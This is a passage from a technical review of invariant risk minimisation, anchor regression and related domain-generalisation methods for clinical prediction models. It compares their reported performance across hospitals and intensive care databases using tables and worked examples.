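Another version of the experiment tested the advice to train on varied sites. The researchers added noise to each patient's admission weight. The noise depended on whether the patient died, and its strength differed between training regions. Making the regions more different raised the score from 0.388 to 0.556 for pooled training and from 0.386 to 0.557 for IRM, so both methods improved by about the same amount.

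The experiment closest to hidden confounding used sex as the hidden variable. Zhang and colleagues selectively removed patients so that death rates in the Midwest sample were 80% for men and 5% for women, compared with 10% for men and 50% for women in the South, the test region. They then removed sex from the inputs, although a network could still partly infer it from height and weight. Pooled training scored 0.766 and IRM 0.760. When sex was included as an input, the scores fell to 0.652 and 0.648 because the relationship between sex and death varied between regions. Frailty in the three-hospital example differs from sex in this respect, since its effect on death is the same everywhere.

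### Regions and hospitals that barely differ

Without a planted signal, the same intensive care data could not properly test whether IRM helps when hospitals differ. Networks trained on pooled data from the Midwest, West and Northeast scored 0.879 in the South, while a network trained on the South's own patients scored 0.852. Pooled training already worked well in the South, so IRM's lower score of 0.870 there is not evidence against using it at a hospital that truly differs. It does show that IRM can reduce performance when pooled training is adequate. When Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty weights step by step, performance in the South got worse, and the weights that amounted to pooled training did best.

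Each region combines many hospitals (69 in the Midwest, for example), which may average out differences in their practices. Spathis and Hyland (2022) therefore searched for individual hospitals that differed, in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*. They took the 127 eICU hospitals with at least 50 suitable patients and left out each in turn, training on the other 126 and recording how much the AUROC fell at the one left out. They used the largest hospitals in the fifth with the biggest falls for testing, and the rest of that fifth for tuning.

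A network trained without data from the test hospitals scored 0.71 on their patients. A network trained only on patients from those hospitals also scored 0.71, and one trained on all the data scored 0.72. When all three were trained on the same number of patients, their scores fell to 0.68, 0.67 and 0.69 but remained close. The patients at these hospitals seem to have been harder for any model to rank.

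The search may have been part of the problem, because a list of the largest falls in AUROC will include hospitals where it fell by chance. About 11% of eICU patients die, so a hospital with 50 patients would have only five or six deaths. The final comparison was also imprecise, with confidence intervals about 0.15 wide. Spathis and Hyland suggest that harmonising eICU's records may have removed differences between hospitals, and that the risk of death given basic intensive care measurements may not vary much between them. They expected length of stay to be a better test because it depends more on how a hospital operates.

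### Twelve years at one hospital

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested invariance methods on data that shifted over time within one hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They treated three periods between 2008 and 2016 as training sites and tested on data from 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, their neural networks predicted whether a patient would die, develop sepsis, need a ventilator or stay more than three further days.

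Changes in practice at the hospital affected model performance on some of these tasks. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 and tested on data from 2017–2019. Retraining on all the data up to 2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049, depending on the task, but could still leave it as much as 0.071 below that of a model trained on 2017–2019 data.

IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and two other methods did about as well as pooled training on the same years. Some did significantly better or worse on some tasks, but the differences were always small. Three of the methods can also use patients whose outcomes are unknown. Giving them up to 1,500 such patients from 2017–2019 did not improve the results.

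Guo and colleagues expressed the sepsis results as numbers of patients. Of 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 would develop sepsis. With an alert at a predicted risk of 10%, the model trained on 2008–2010 data would miss five of them and raise 32 false alarms. The pooled model trained on data up to 2016 would miss three and raise 29 false alarms. An invariance method given the unlabelled patient data would also miss three and raise 28.

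Guo and colleagues tuned the penalties on patients from 2014–2016, the training period closest to the test, and this mostly selected weights too small to affect training. Such small weights might not test the methods fairly, but the researchers also tried larger ones, which did not improve performance in 2017–2019.

### Four intensive care databases

The largest of these comparisons is *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* by Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023). They harmonised 334,812 intensive care stays from four databases and kept 311,400 after exclusions. The databases were MIMIC-IV from Boston, the multi-hospital eICU, one from Amsterdam and one from a Swiss hospital. The networks predicted death in intensive care after the first 24 hours. They also predicted, at every hour of a stay, whether acute kidney injury or sepsis would begin within six hours.

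The inputs were age, sex, height, weight and 48 measurements over time. The networks also received a marker for each missing value, so the inputs recorded whether staff had ordered a test as well as its result. In the table, each row is a training source and each column is a test source. "Other three" means the network was trained on every database except the one in the column.

| Outcome | Trained on | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | Boston |
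| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| | Switzerland | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| | eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.848 |
| | Boston | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| | Other three | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| | Switzerland | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| | eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
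| | Boston | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| | Other three | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.673 |
| | Switzerland | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
| | eICU | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| | Boston | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.697 | 0.816 |
| | Other three | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

The largest fall is 0.240, when the Amsterdam kidney model is tested on Swiss patients. A Swiss model scores 0.826 on those patients, so 0.181 of the fall comes from using an imported model instead of a local one, and 0.059 reflects patients who are harder to rank. The eICU sepsis model scores higher in Boston (0.764) than on eICU data (0.741), but still 0.052 below a Boston model (0.816).

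Some of this drop in performance comes from differences in how conditions were identified in each database. The Swiss and eICU data lacked usable records of microbiological cultures, so the researchers identified suspected infection from antibiotics alone. Kidney injury is defined partly by urine output. The Swiss database records the rate of urine output directly, but the researchers had to calculate it for the other databases. This may help explain why kidney models did so badly in Switzerland.

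Pooling the other three databases beat the best single source in six of the 12 columns, including all four for sepsis and none for kidney injury. This comparison favours the single source, because a developer cannot know beforehand which one will be best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk at the new site. They also fell short of local models by 0.011 to 0.143, so invariance methods had room to improve on pooling, unlike in the eICU regions.

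Rockenschaub and colleagues trained five such methods, but not IRM itself, on three of four databases at a time and tested them on the fourth. With three outcomes and four test databases, there are 12 comparisons with pooled training for each method. The table shows the average, best and worst change in AUROC, calculated from their results.

| Method | Average change | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
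| GroupDRO | +0.001 | +0.015 | −0.014 |
| CORAL | −0.007 | +0.030 | −0.081 |
| MLDG | −0.010 | +0.010 | −0.061 |
| VREx | −0.038 | +0.071 | −0.148 |
| Fishr | −0.112 | +0.047 | −0.203 |

The only large gain came from VREx, which raised the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754. For the same outcome, it lowered the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.802 in Amsterdam, from 0.835 to 0.746 in Boston and from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU. A developer without the Swiss outcomes could not have known that VREx would help there.

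GroupDRO was the only method that was never significantly worse than pooled training, and it was significantly better in two comparisons. But the threshold for significance was p < 0.1, and sixty comparisons at that level would produce about six significant differences even if no method had any effect.

The tuning was probably unfair to VREx and Fishr. Rockenschaub and colleagues chose settings on held-out patients from the training databases, and searched penalty weights for CORAL, VREx and Fishr only between 100 and 10,000. This range excluded weights near zero, which would have reproduced pooled training. If the training errors at three sites had a standard deviation of 0.05, and so a variance of 0.0025, even the smallest weight would add 0.25 to the loss, which could be as large as the prediction error. A wider search might have avoided the worst results in the table, but mostly by making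 these methods behave like pooled training.

### Studies that found a benefit

The most persuasive result in favour of IRM comes from a study proposing a competing method. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) examines the task of extracting patients' diagnoses from clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the disease. The researchers trained language models on MIMIC-III, an earlier database from the same Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from outside that database.

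IRM, GroupDRO and two other established remedies all beat ordinary training on notes from outside MIMIC-III. None of them helped on new notes from MIMIC-III, which is expected if style is informative at the hospital where the model learned it. The same pattern appeared when the models divided notes into sections. The result for IRM deserves some weight because researchers who introduce a method have little reason to overstate the performance of the methods they compare it with.

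Their own method did better still. It estimates what a discharge summary would have looked like if another caregiver had written it, and adds these invented versions to the training data. Let x be the list of numbers by which a language model represents a note. For patient i and caregiver c, the estimate is

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre)

Here xᵢ,pre is an earlier progress note for patient i. At that stage, patient j had the same caregiver as patient i and similar drugs and laboratory results, but caregiver c wrote patient j's discharge summary. The bracket is the change in patient j's notes, and the method assumes that patient i's notes would have changed in the same way. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 on the outside notes.

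To use the method, developers must know where the misleading signal comes from, and most do not. The method also assumes that, after adjusting for drugs, laboratory results and similar data, no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of caregiver and what the note contains. If doctors send patients who look frail to a particular colleague, and nobody records frailty, the method could wrongly treat signs of frailty as part of that colleague's style.

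The favourable evidence from X-rays is weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which IRM games, tested on pneumonia in four X-ray datasets, gave marginal improvements at unseen sites. Bellot and van der Schaar tested their own method on pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the training and test data came largely from the same sources.

Two methods from 2026 had larger reported gains on hospital records. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained models on data from three hospital systems and tested them on a fourth, predicting death, readmission and sudden deterioration. They combined two penalties. The first increases when a second network can identify the hospital from the learned representation. The second is the squared distance between the best linear classifiers at different hospitals.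 Arjovsky and colleagues had considered this form and rejected it because its value can jump suddenly.

At the fourth system the AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training on the same architecture, and the calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.039. With the classifier penalty alone the AUROC was 0.831, and with the hospital penalty alone it was 0.834. Performance at the training hospitals was no worse than with ordinary training (0.867 against 0.865).

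These gains would be important if they were repeated elsewhere, but they come from a single held-out system. Zhang and Li report no error bars and don't explain how they set the penalty weights. The other baselines were ways of pretraining the network, so the study does not show whether CORAL or GroupDRO would have done as well. Zhang and Li also assume that local practice affects what staff record but not the outcome, which is doubtful when the outcome is death, because death depends on treatment.

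Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, addressed the way patients enter a dataset. A memory clinic may enrol older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it, so that every sign of age looks like a sign of disease. Instead of deleting information about age, the method uses it to interpret the other measurements and subtracts the evidence that came from enrolment. For a disease state s compared with a reference state 0, the remaining evidence in a patient's features z is

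T(z) = log [p(z | s) / p(z | 0)] − log [p(U | s) / p(U | 0)]

where U is the part of z whose relationship with the disease changes between cohorts. The theory requires at least three training cohorts that enrol patients differently, and it treats measurement as the same in all of them.

In simulated data where the enrolment pattern reversed, the correction raised the AUROC for the disease state from 0.043 to 0.883. For deaths in intensive care, DISCERN beat matched pooled training by 0.036 and 0.035 in the two directions between eICU and Boston, a result that Zhu and colleagues call exploratory. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that the entire loss from importing a death model was 0.021 from eICU to Boston and 0.035 in the other direction. The two studies used different set-ups, but DISCERN's gains are at least as large as these losses, which suggests either that Zhu and colleagues' pooled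 baseline lost more in transfer or that some of the gain came from modelling patients better in general.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, defined environments by diagnosis instead of by hospital, using the standard hierarchy of disease codes. Their algorithm determines whether heart failure, for example, should form its own group or join other cardiovascular diseases, then removes the part of each patient's representation that reflects the group. They report beating eight other methods on four tasks, with up to 12.8% more area under the precision–recall curve than the strongest of them. That percentage is relative, so it cannot be compared with the AUROC differences above. The gain also concerns differences between groups of patients, and a method that handles those well may still rely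 on one hospital's testing habits.

### Why pooled training is hard to beat

Excessive similarity between sites explains the null result for the eICU regions, but not the results for Spanish X-rays or the four databases, where local models were clearly better. A more plausible explanation for those results is that there were too few sites. The X-ray experiment had two training sites, and the others had three. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result, three sites can expose at most two unstable signals, and hospitals surely differ in more than two ways. The two studies that tested invariance methods on eICU also lost many possible comparisons by merging its hospitals, one into regions and the other into a single source. More databases are becoming available, and Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which a related method, anchor regression, helped models transfer between nine of them.

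Yet IRM ranked patients worse than chance even though the false clue was a single signal whose strength differed between three regions. The number of sites cannot explain that failure, and neither can the lack of a stable signal, because the clinical measurements alone gave an AUROC of about 0.88. Tuning explains much more of it, since the same methods did far better once the researchers chose settings in a region where the clue was useless. On real shifts, though, better tuning has not helped. Tuning on NIH did not improve IRM's results in Spain, and larger penalties did not improve results in Boston.

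It is harder to know whether real records contain a strong stable signal. When Rockenschaub and colleagues trained one network on all four databases, it scored 0.815 for kidney injury in Switzerland, close to the local model's 0.826. One network can therefore serve every site, but it may do so by distinguishing the Swiss records from the others and using different relationships for them. For pneumonia, training on the Spanish images together with the other X-rays gave 0.812, below the 0.841 from Spanish images alone. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but it would be expected if "pneumonia" meant something slightly different in the Spanish labels.

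Penalties can also remove useful information. If death is more common at one hospital, a representation that predicts death well will usually contain some information about which hospital a patient is in. Removing all of that information therefore reduces accuracy. VREx also penalises differences that come only from how hard patients are to predict. Predicting each database's average death rate for every patient gives a cross-entropy of 0.21 in eICU, where 5.5% of patients died, and 0.44 in Amsterdam, where 15.8% did. This is probably not the main reason for VREx's poor results, because its performance fell only a little for deaths and much more for kidney injury and sepsis.

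For real shifts, the existing experiments cannot show whether IRM fails to improve on pooled training because there are too few sites or because there is no stable signal. A better experiment would hold the number of patients fixed and vary how many hospitals the penalty treats as separate sites, from three to perhaps 50. If IRM improved on pooled training as the number of sites grew, the shortage of sites would be the likely cause. The experiment would also need test hospitals where local models are clearly better. Spathis and Hyland's search suggests that death in eICU is the wrong outcome for finding such hospitals.

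## Partial invariance and the case for keeping site information

A model that ignores every signal that varies between hospitals may have little left to predict from. Lasko and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because clinical practice makes nearly everything in a patient's record unstable. Instead of discarding unstable signals, developers can limit how much a model relies on them, according to how different they expect the next hospital to be. They can also keep the signals and try to learn what they mean at each hospital.

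### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a linear method for limiting this reliance. An anchor is a recorded variable that creates differences in the data and that the inputs, the outcome and the hidden confounders do not influence. In hospital data it can be the hospital itself. The method then minimises

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (γ − 1) · nₑ · r̄ₑ² ]

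where ŷᵢ is the prediction for patient i, nₑ is the number of patients at hospital e, and r̄ₑ is the average of y − ŷ there. The penalty applies to a model that underestimates risk on average at one hospital and overestimates it at another.

At γ = 1, anchor regression has no penalty and is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the average error at each hospital shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, which estimates the relationship only from differences between hospitals. That limit is the causal effect if the hospital affects the outcome only through the model's inputs. If the hospital also affects the outcome or a hidden confounder directly, the guarantee about prediction still holds, but the coefficients lose their causal meaning.

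The guarantee assumes that the same linear equations hold at every hospital and that hospitals differ only by amounts added to the variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the anchor loss then equals the worst expected squared error over possible new hospitals whose shifts go in the directions seen in training and are up to √γ times as large. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) therefore describes γ as a multiplier on the heterogeneity in the training data.

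In their example, an anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is hidden, and

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

with H and both noise terms having variance 1. Working through the algebra, the fitted coefficient of X is (4 + γ) / (2 + γ). The table gives the squared error at a new site that adds t to X in place of A.

| γ | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
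| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Very large (causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however large the shift, but it is the best of the four only when t exceeds about 3.5. It also gives no protection when the hidden confounder shifts. In a second simulation with such shifts, it did worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size.

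In the three-hospital example, anchor regression on A and B moves towards predicting 19% for everyone, as IRM does. It moves slowly, because the share of patients with a test order differs by only 16 percentage points between the two hospitals. Halving the gap between the predictions with and without an order takes a γ of about 39.

The guarantee does not cover Hospital C at any γ, because frailty affects ordering differently there, which is a change in the equations themselves. C's averages (orders for 48% of patients and a death rate of 19%) still place it between A and B by the method's measure.

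### Nine intensive care databases

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, ran the largest test of the method so far, on 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure within eight hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They also predicted two related blood measurements, lactate four hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead.

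Because linear models may miss interactions between clinical variables, they also developed anchor boosting. Ordinary boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. Anchor boosting instead fits each new tree to the gradient of the anchor loss, so the tree also corrects a hospital's average error. It then sets the prediction at the end of each branch to minimise the anchor loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, the penalty uses the gradient of the log-likelihood in place of y − ŷ. The guarantee for linear models does not extend to trees, but trees do not extrapolate beyond the predictions they learned in training, which limits how badly they can fail on unusual patients.

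Londschien and colleagues tested on each of six core databases in turn after training on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing, because the patients or records in these differed most: a group of Chicago hospitals, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at another Chinese hospital.

For creatinine, anchor boosting cut the mean squared error by about 1% at four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear version cut it by 1% to 3% at Salzburg and the two Chinese hospitals. For kidney injury, the area under the precision–recall curve improved by about 4% at the children's hospital and about 1% at some others. Several databases showed no clear gain.

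To judge whether a 1% improvement matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients a purely local model would need to match the external one. They trained local models on 25 patients, then 35, 50 and so on, using 20 random samples at each size. At four databases, matching the best anchor models took around twice as many local patients as matching the unpenalised ones. A local model's error falls slowly once it has been trained on a few thousand patients, so even a 1% improvement can require many more. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models, so the 3% gain there mattered little.

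These gains assume a well-chosen γ, and choosing it is difficult. Leaving out one core database at a time usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three that differed most. Choosing γ by the worst result instead of the average is also problematic, because some databases are harder for any model. Prior knowledge of the likely shift is not enough either, because the best γ also depends on ordinary regularisation, which shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting. When Londschien and colleagues made that regularisation ten times stronger in the linear models, the best γ fell about tenfold.

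Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors, including diagnosis codes and individual patient identifiers. Doctors assign the codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient and violate the method's assumptions. The error still fell on some databases, which they take as a sign that the method tolerates such violations. Part of the gain could also come from regularisation in general and have little to do with differences between hospitals.

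Londschien and colleagues' result is more encouraging than that of Rockenschaub and colleagues, who compared methods on four databases and found that none reliably beat pooled training. But Londschien and colleagues used more databases, different outcomes and a different penalty, and it is unclear which of these explains the better result.

### Equal gradients instead of zero gradients

IRMv1 penalises any non-zero gradient of the error at a training site. Bellot and van der Schaar argue that this is the wrong target when there is a hidden confounder. Even the true causal model then makes errors that correlate with its inputs, so its gradient is not zero. If the confounder contributes equally at every site, though, the gradient is the same everywhere. Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), therefore minimises

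average error + λ · Varₑ(gₑ)

where gₑ is the gradient of the error at site e with respect to the classifier's weights. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the solution moves towards the causal one, provided that the sites differ in enough ways to identify it. Intermediate values give a compromise.

In a simulation with a hidden confounder, the first input was an effect of the outcome and the second was a cause, so the causal coefficients were 0 and 1. Ordinary training estimated 0.91 and −1.02, and IRM estimated 0.75 and −0.76. Requiring equal gradients gave 0.01 and 0.95.

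The difference also matters in the hospital example when the training sites are A and the hospital with A's ordering rule but twice as many frail patients. The table gives the actual risks there and the rules each method would learn from the two hospitals. The DIRM calculation uses a single multiplier in place of the classifier's weights, as IRMv1 does.

| | With an order | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
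| Actual risk at A | 34% | 11% |
| Actual risk at the frailer hospital | 38% | 14% |
| Pooled training | 36% | 12.5% |
| IRMv1, very large λ | −1% | 10% |
| Anchor regression, very large γ | 44% | 6% |
| DIRM, very large λ | 45% | 10% |

IRMv1 ranks patients backwards. The other two penalties make the model rely more on the order, which is sensible if future hospitals differ only in frailty, because the order then reliably indicates frailty. At a hospital with 90% frail patients, the anchor rule would correctly predict the average risk of 37%, while the pooled model would predict 32%. The anchor rule would still be worse for individuals, predicting a 6% risk for patients without an order when 25% of them die. Anchor regression controls only the average error at each site, and yes-or-no outcomes do not follow its linear equations.

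Bellot and van der Schaar bound the error over weighted combinations of the training sites, where some weights can be negative. For example, twice the frailer hospital minus A gives a hospital with 90% frail patients. No combination of these two hospitals gives hospital C, because both follow A's ordering rule. Bellot and van der Schaar acknowledge that their method does not in general protect against kinds of shift that are absent from the training data.

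They tested DIRM on three medical tasks. The table gives accuracy on the test data, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Pneumonia | Parkinson's disease | Survival after heart failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 52.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| IRM | 58.6% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| DIRM | 63.1% | 72.4% | 77.6% |

For pneumonia, the researchers mixed X-rays from NIH and a hospital in Guangzhou so that most positive images came from NIH in training and from Guangzhou in testing. This favours methods that ignore the source of an image. The heart-failure experiment is closer to the problem of an unrecorded cause. They deleted patients' ages, which affect both blood pressure and survival, then trained on four studies and tested on a fifth. DIRM had a modest advantage of about two percentage points, with standard deviations of around one point for each method.

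### Learning a different relationship at each site

Reddy and colleagues go further and argue that when hidden confounders shift, good prediction requires relationships specific to each site. In their simulation, Y rises with X within every site, but the hidden confounder makes sites with higher X have lower Y on average. A regression on X alone therefore has a negative slope, an example of Simpson's paradox. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO behaved similarly to this regression.

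Telling the model about the site corrected the slope. Suppose that the average outcome at a site is 4 − m, where m is the site's average X, and that within a site Y rises by one for each unit of X. Then

Y = 4 + X − 2m

A regression that includes both X and m recovers the correct slope of 1, and a new site can calculate m from its patients' inputs without knowing any outcomes. Reddy and colleagues used the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X at each site. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder reduced the error further.

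The approach depends on site averages meaning the same thing at every site, and in the hospital example they don't. At A, where 34% of patients have an order, an order is associated with a risk about 22 percentage points higher. At B, where 50% have one, the risk is the same with or without an order. A model that interpolated between A and B would predict that an order raises the risk by about 3 points at C, where 48% of patients have one, but the risk there is 10 points lower with an order.

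The general argument uses mutual information, I(Y; Z), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. With E for the site, φ for the model's features and Ŷ for its prediction, a rearranged version of their starting point is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the outcome within each site, and the last is the information the model does not use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the middle terms cancel when a hidden confounder shifts and the features are either causes or effects of the outcome. A model should then maximise the within-site information, even if this requires a different relationship at each site.

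The cancellation does not hold in general. Between A and the frailer hospital, knowing the hospital provides 0.008 bits of information about death, but only 0.001 bits once the test order is known. The theorem covers inputs that affect death, and the test in this example does not, but giving it a slight effect would not make the two amounts equal. The argument is a good reason to value information within sites, but it does not prove that an invariant model must be worse.

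Reddy and colleagues also tested methods on eight real datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension. They divided the inputs into those that clearly cause the outcome, those that arguably do, and the rest. The table gives average accuracy at new sites.

| Method | Causal inputs only | Adding arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
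| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, so they may understate what IRM and VREx can do with careful tuning. Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal inputs. Adding the rest raised accuracy by two points for IRM and 0.3 points for boosted trees, and slightly lowered it for the other three methods.

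The evidence that hidden confounding caused the shifts is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer confounding from finding every kind of shift in all eight datasets, but differences in measurement or selection could produce the same pattern. Their estimates of concept shift are also about 2 for seven of the datasets, which is impossible because no variable can provide more than 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome.

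In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models using all the inputs with models restricted to causal ones, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with all the inputs were more accurate in every task, both at the training sites and at new sites. Restricting the inputs did not reduce the drop in accuracy at new sites either. Causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than ordinary training on the causal inputs, and the results held up when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in classifying the inputs.

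*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems that may also explain the results of the hospital experiments: researchers can rarely tell from the training sites which inputs are invariant, and the invariant inputs may be only weak predictors.

### When practice reverses

Benchmarks can only measure performance at the new sites they contain. If an unstable signal is weaker at most of those sites but has the same direction, keeping it will usually help. At hospital C the signal reverses, and keeping it makes the ranking worse than chance, as happened when Zhang and colleagues reversed their planted clue.

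Whether to keep the test order therefore depends on how common hospitals like C are. Compared with predicting 19% for everyone, the pooled model's squared error is 0.008 lower at A and 0.008 higher at C. If every future hospital resembled A or C, predicting 19% would have the lower average error only if more than half resembled C. A developer who cares about average error should keep the test order unless reversals are that common, but one who must avoid serious failure at any hospital might drop it even if reversals are rare. Nastl and Hardt's results are more relevant to reducing average error than to avoiding serious failure at every hospital.

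### Separating practice from disease

Lasko and colleagues propose keeping the unstable information but confining it to one part of the model. A process model, trained separately for each hospital, estimates the underlying causes and effects of disease from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, predicts the outcome from those estimates.

In the three-hospital example, the process model would estimate the chance that a patient is frail. Among patients with an order, this is 79% at A and 12.5% at C. The shared disease model would hold the risks of death for frail patients (40%) and others (10%). At C, the two parts together give

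0.125 × 0.40 + 0.875 × 0.10 = 13.75%

which is the correct risk. To build its process model, C would have to assess frailty in a sample of patients, but it would not have to wait to see who died.

The best evidence for this design comes from eye scans. A model for deciding which patients to refer to a specialist had an error rate of 5.5% on the type of scanner used in training and 46% on a second type. Its developers had split it into one network that maps the tissue layers in a scan and another that makes the referral decision from the map. Retraining only the first network on scans from the second type of scanner cut the error rate there to 3%. The developers could do this because they knew which hidden variables mattered and could label them by hand, but for most hospital records nobody knows which hidden variables matter.

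Lasko and colleagues cite one attempt to work without site information, in which researchers extracted 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of health records and used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of the most common liver cancer, in the right order. This suggests that the variables captured real disease processes, but it does not show that the model would work at another hospital. If the hidden variables are estimated inaccurately, site effects can also leak into the disease model.

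Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, combine stable and unstable information in a single network for segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network receives the original image and features from anatomix, an existing model whose output changes little between scanners. With ordinary training, a network given both tends to rely on the image and makes little use of the stable features. Their method, MaskGen, randomly hides some of the inputs during training, so the network has to learn to use both.

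They prove that within any one site, the best predictor that uses both stable and unstable features beats the best one that uses only stable features, provided that the unstable features add information there. But the best combined predictor can differ from site to site, so the proof does not guarantee that one trained in advance will do better at a new hospital.

Diaz and colleagues measured the Dice score, which rates the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0 to 100. On validation scans of the prostate, the model scored 83.7 with the stable features alone, 84.5 with both sources and no masking, and 87.2 with both sources and half the inputs masked. At hospitals that supplied no training data, MaskGen scored 84.7 and ordinary training 83.0. With only five labelled patients to train on, MaskGen scored 64.2 and ordinary training 27.8.

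Across six datasets with different kinds of shift, MaskGen had the best average rank of the ten methods compared. But segmentation is a favourable case, because the outline of a prostate does not depend on why a doctor ordered the scan, whereas a patient's risk of death may be closely related to the reason for a test.

### Refitting with local patients

A hospital that has followed some of its own patients can adjust an external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues chose new coefficients β to minimise

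Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β_source‖²

where the sum covers local patients and β_source holds the external model's coefficients. A large α keeps the model close to the external one, and a small α lets the local data dominate. For boosted trees, they kept the questions that each tree asks and updated only the predictions at the ends of its branches. These became a weighted average of the old values and new ones estimated from local patients.

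The best approach depended on the number of local patients, with three regimes:

- **Very few:** use the external model unchanged.
- **More:** refit the external model on the local patients.
- **Many:** train a local model and ignore the external data.

For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and outcome. They stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Both numbers were lower for Salzburg and the three most unusual databases. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the children's hospital, all the external data were only as useful as about 100 local patients.

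A hospital can also use data from its own patients to choose between models that keep an unstable input and models that drop it. Kostin and colleagues studied this choice for linear regression. Their example is a skin cancer model that can use both the causes and the symptoms of the disease. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether another does too. Developers train a candidate model on the large external dataset for each combination of inputs that might be stable.

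Their procedure first discards candidates that seem clearly worse than a model trained on the local patients alone. If it discards them all, it keeps the local model. Otherwise, it combines the remaining candidates and repeatedly removes those that predict too differently from the combination. With k candidates and n local patients, the procedure can find the best candidate if that candidate's error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(k) / n, provided the external dataset is large enough and its patients are not too different. Kostin and colleagues proved that no procedure can reliably exploit smaller differences.

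Large shifts between hospitals make choosing between models easier because they create large differences in error. At hospital C, comparing squared errors on about 70 patients with known outcomes would favour the constant over the pooled model from A and B about 95% of the time. Telling apart two models with nearly equal errors would take far more patients, but choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

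## Negative controls in epidemiology

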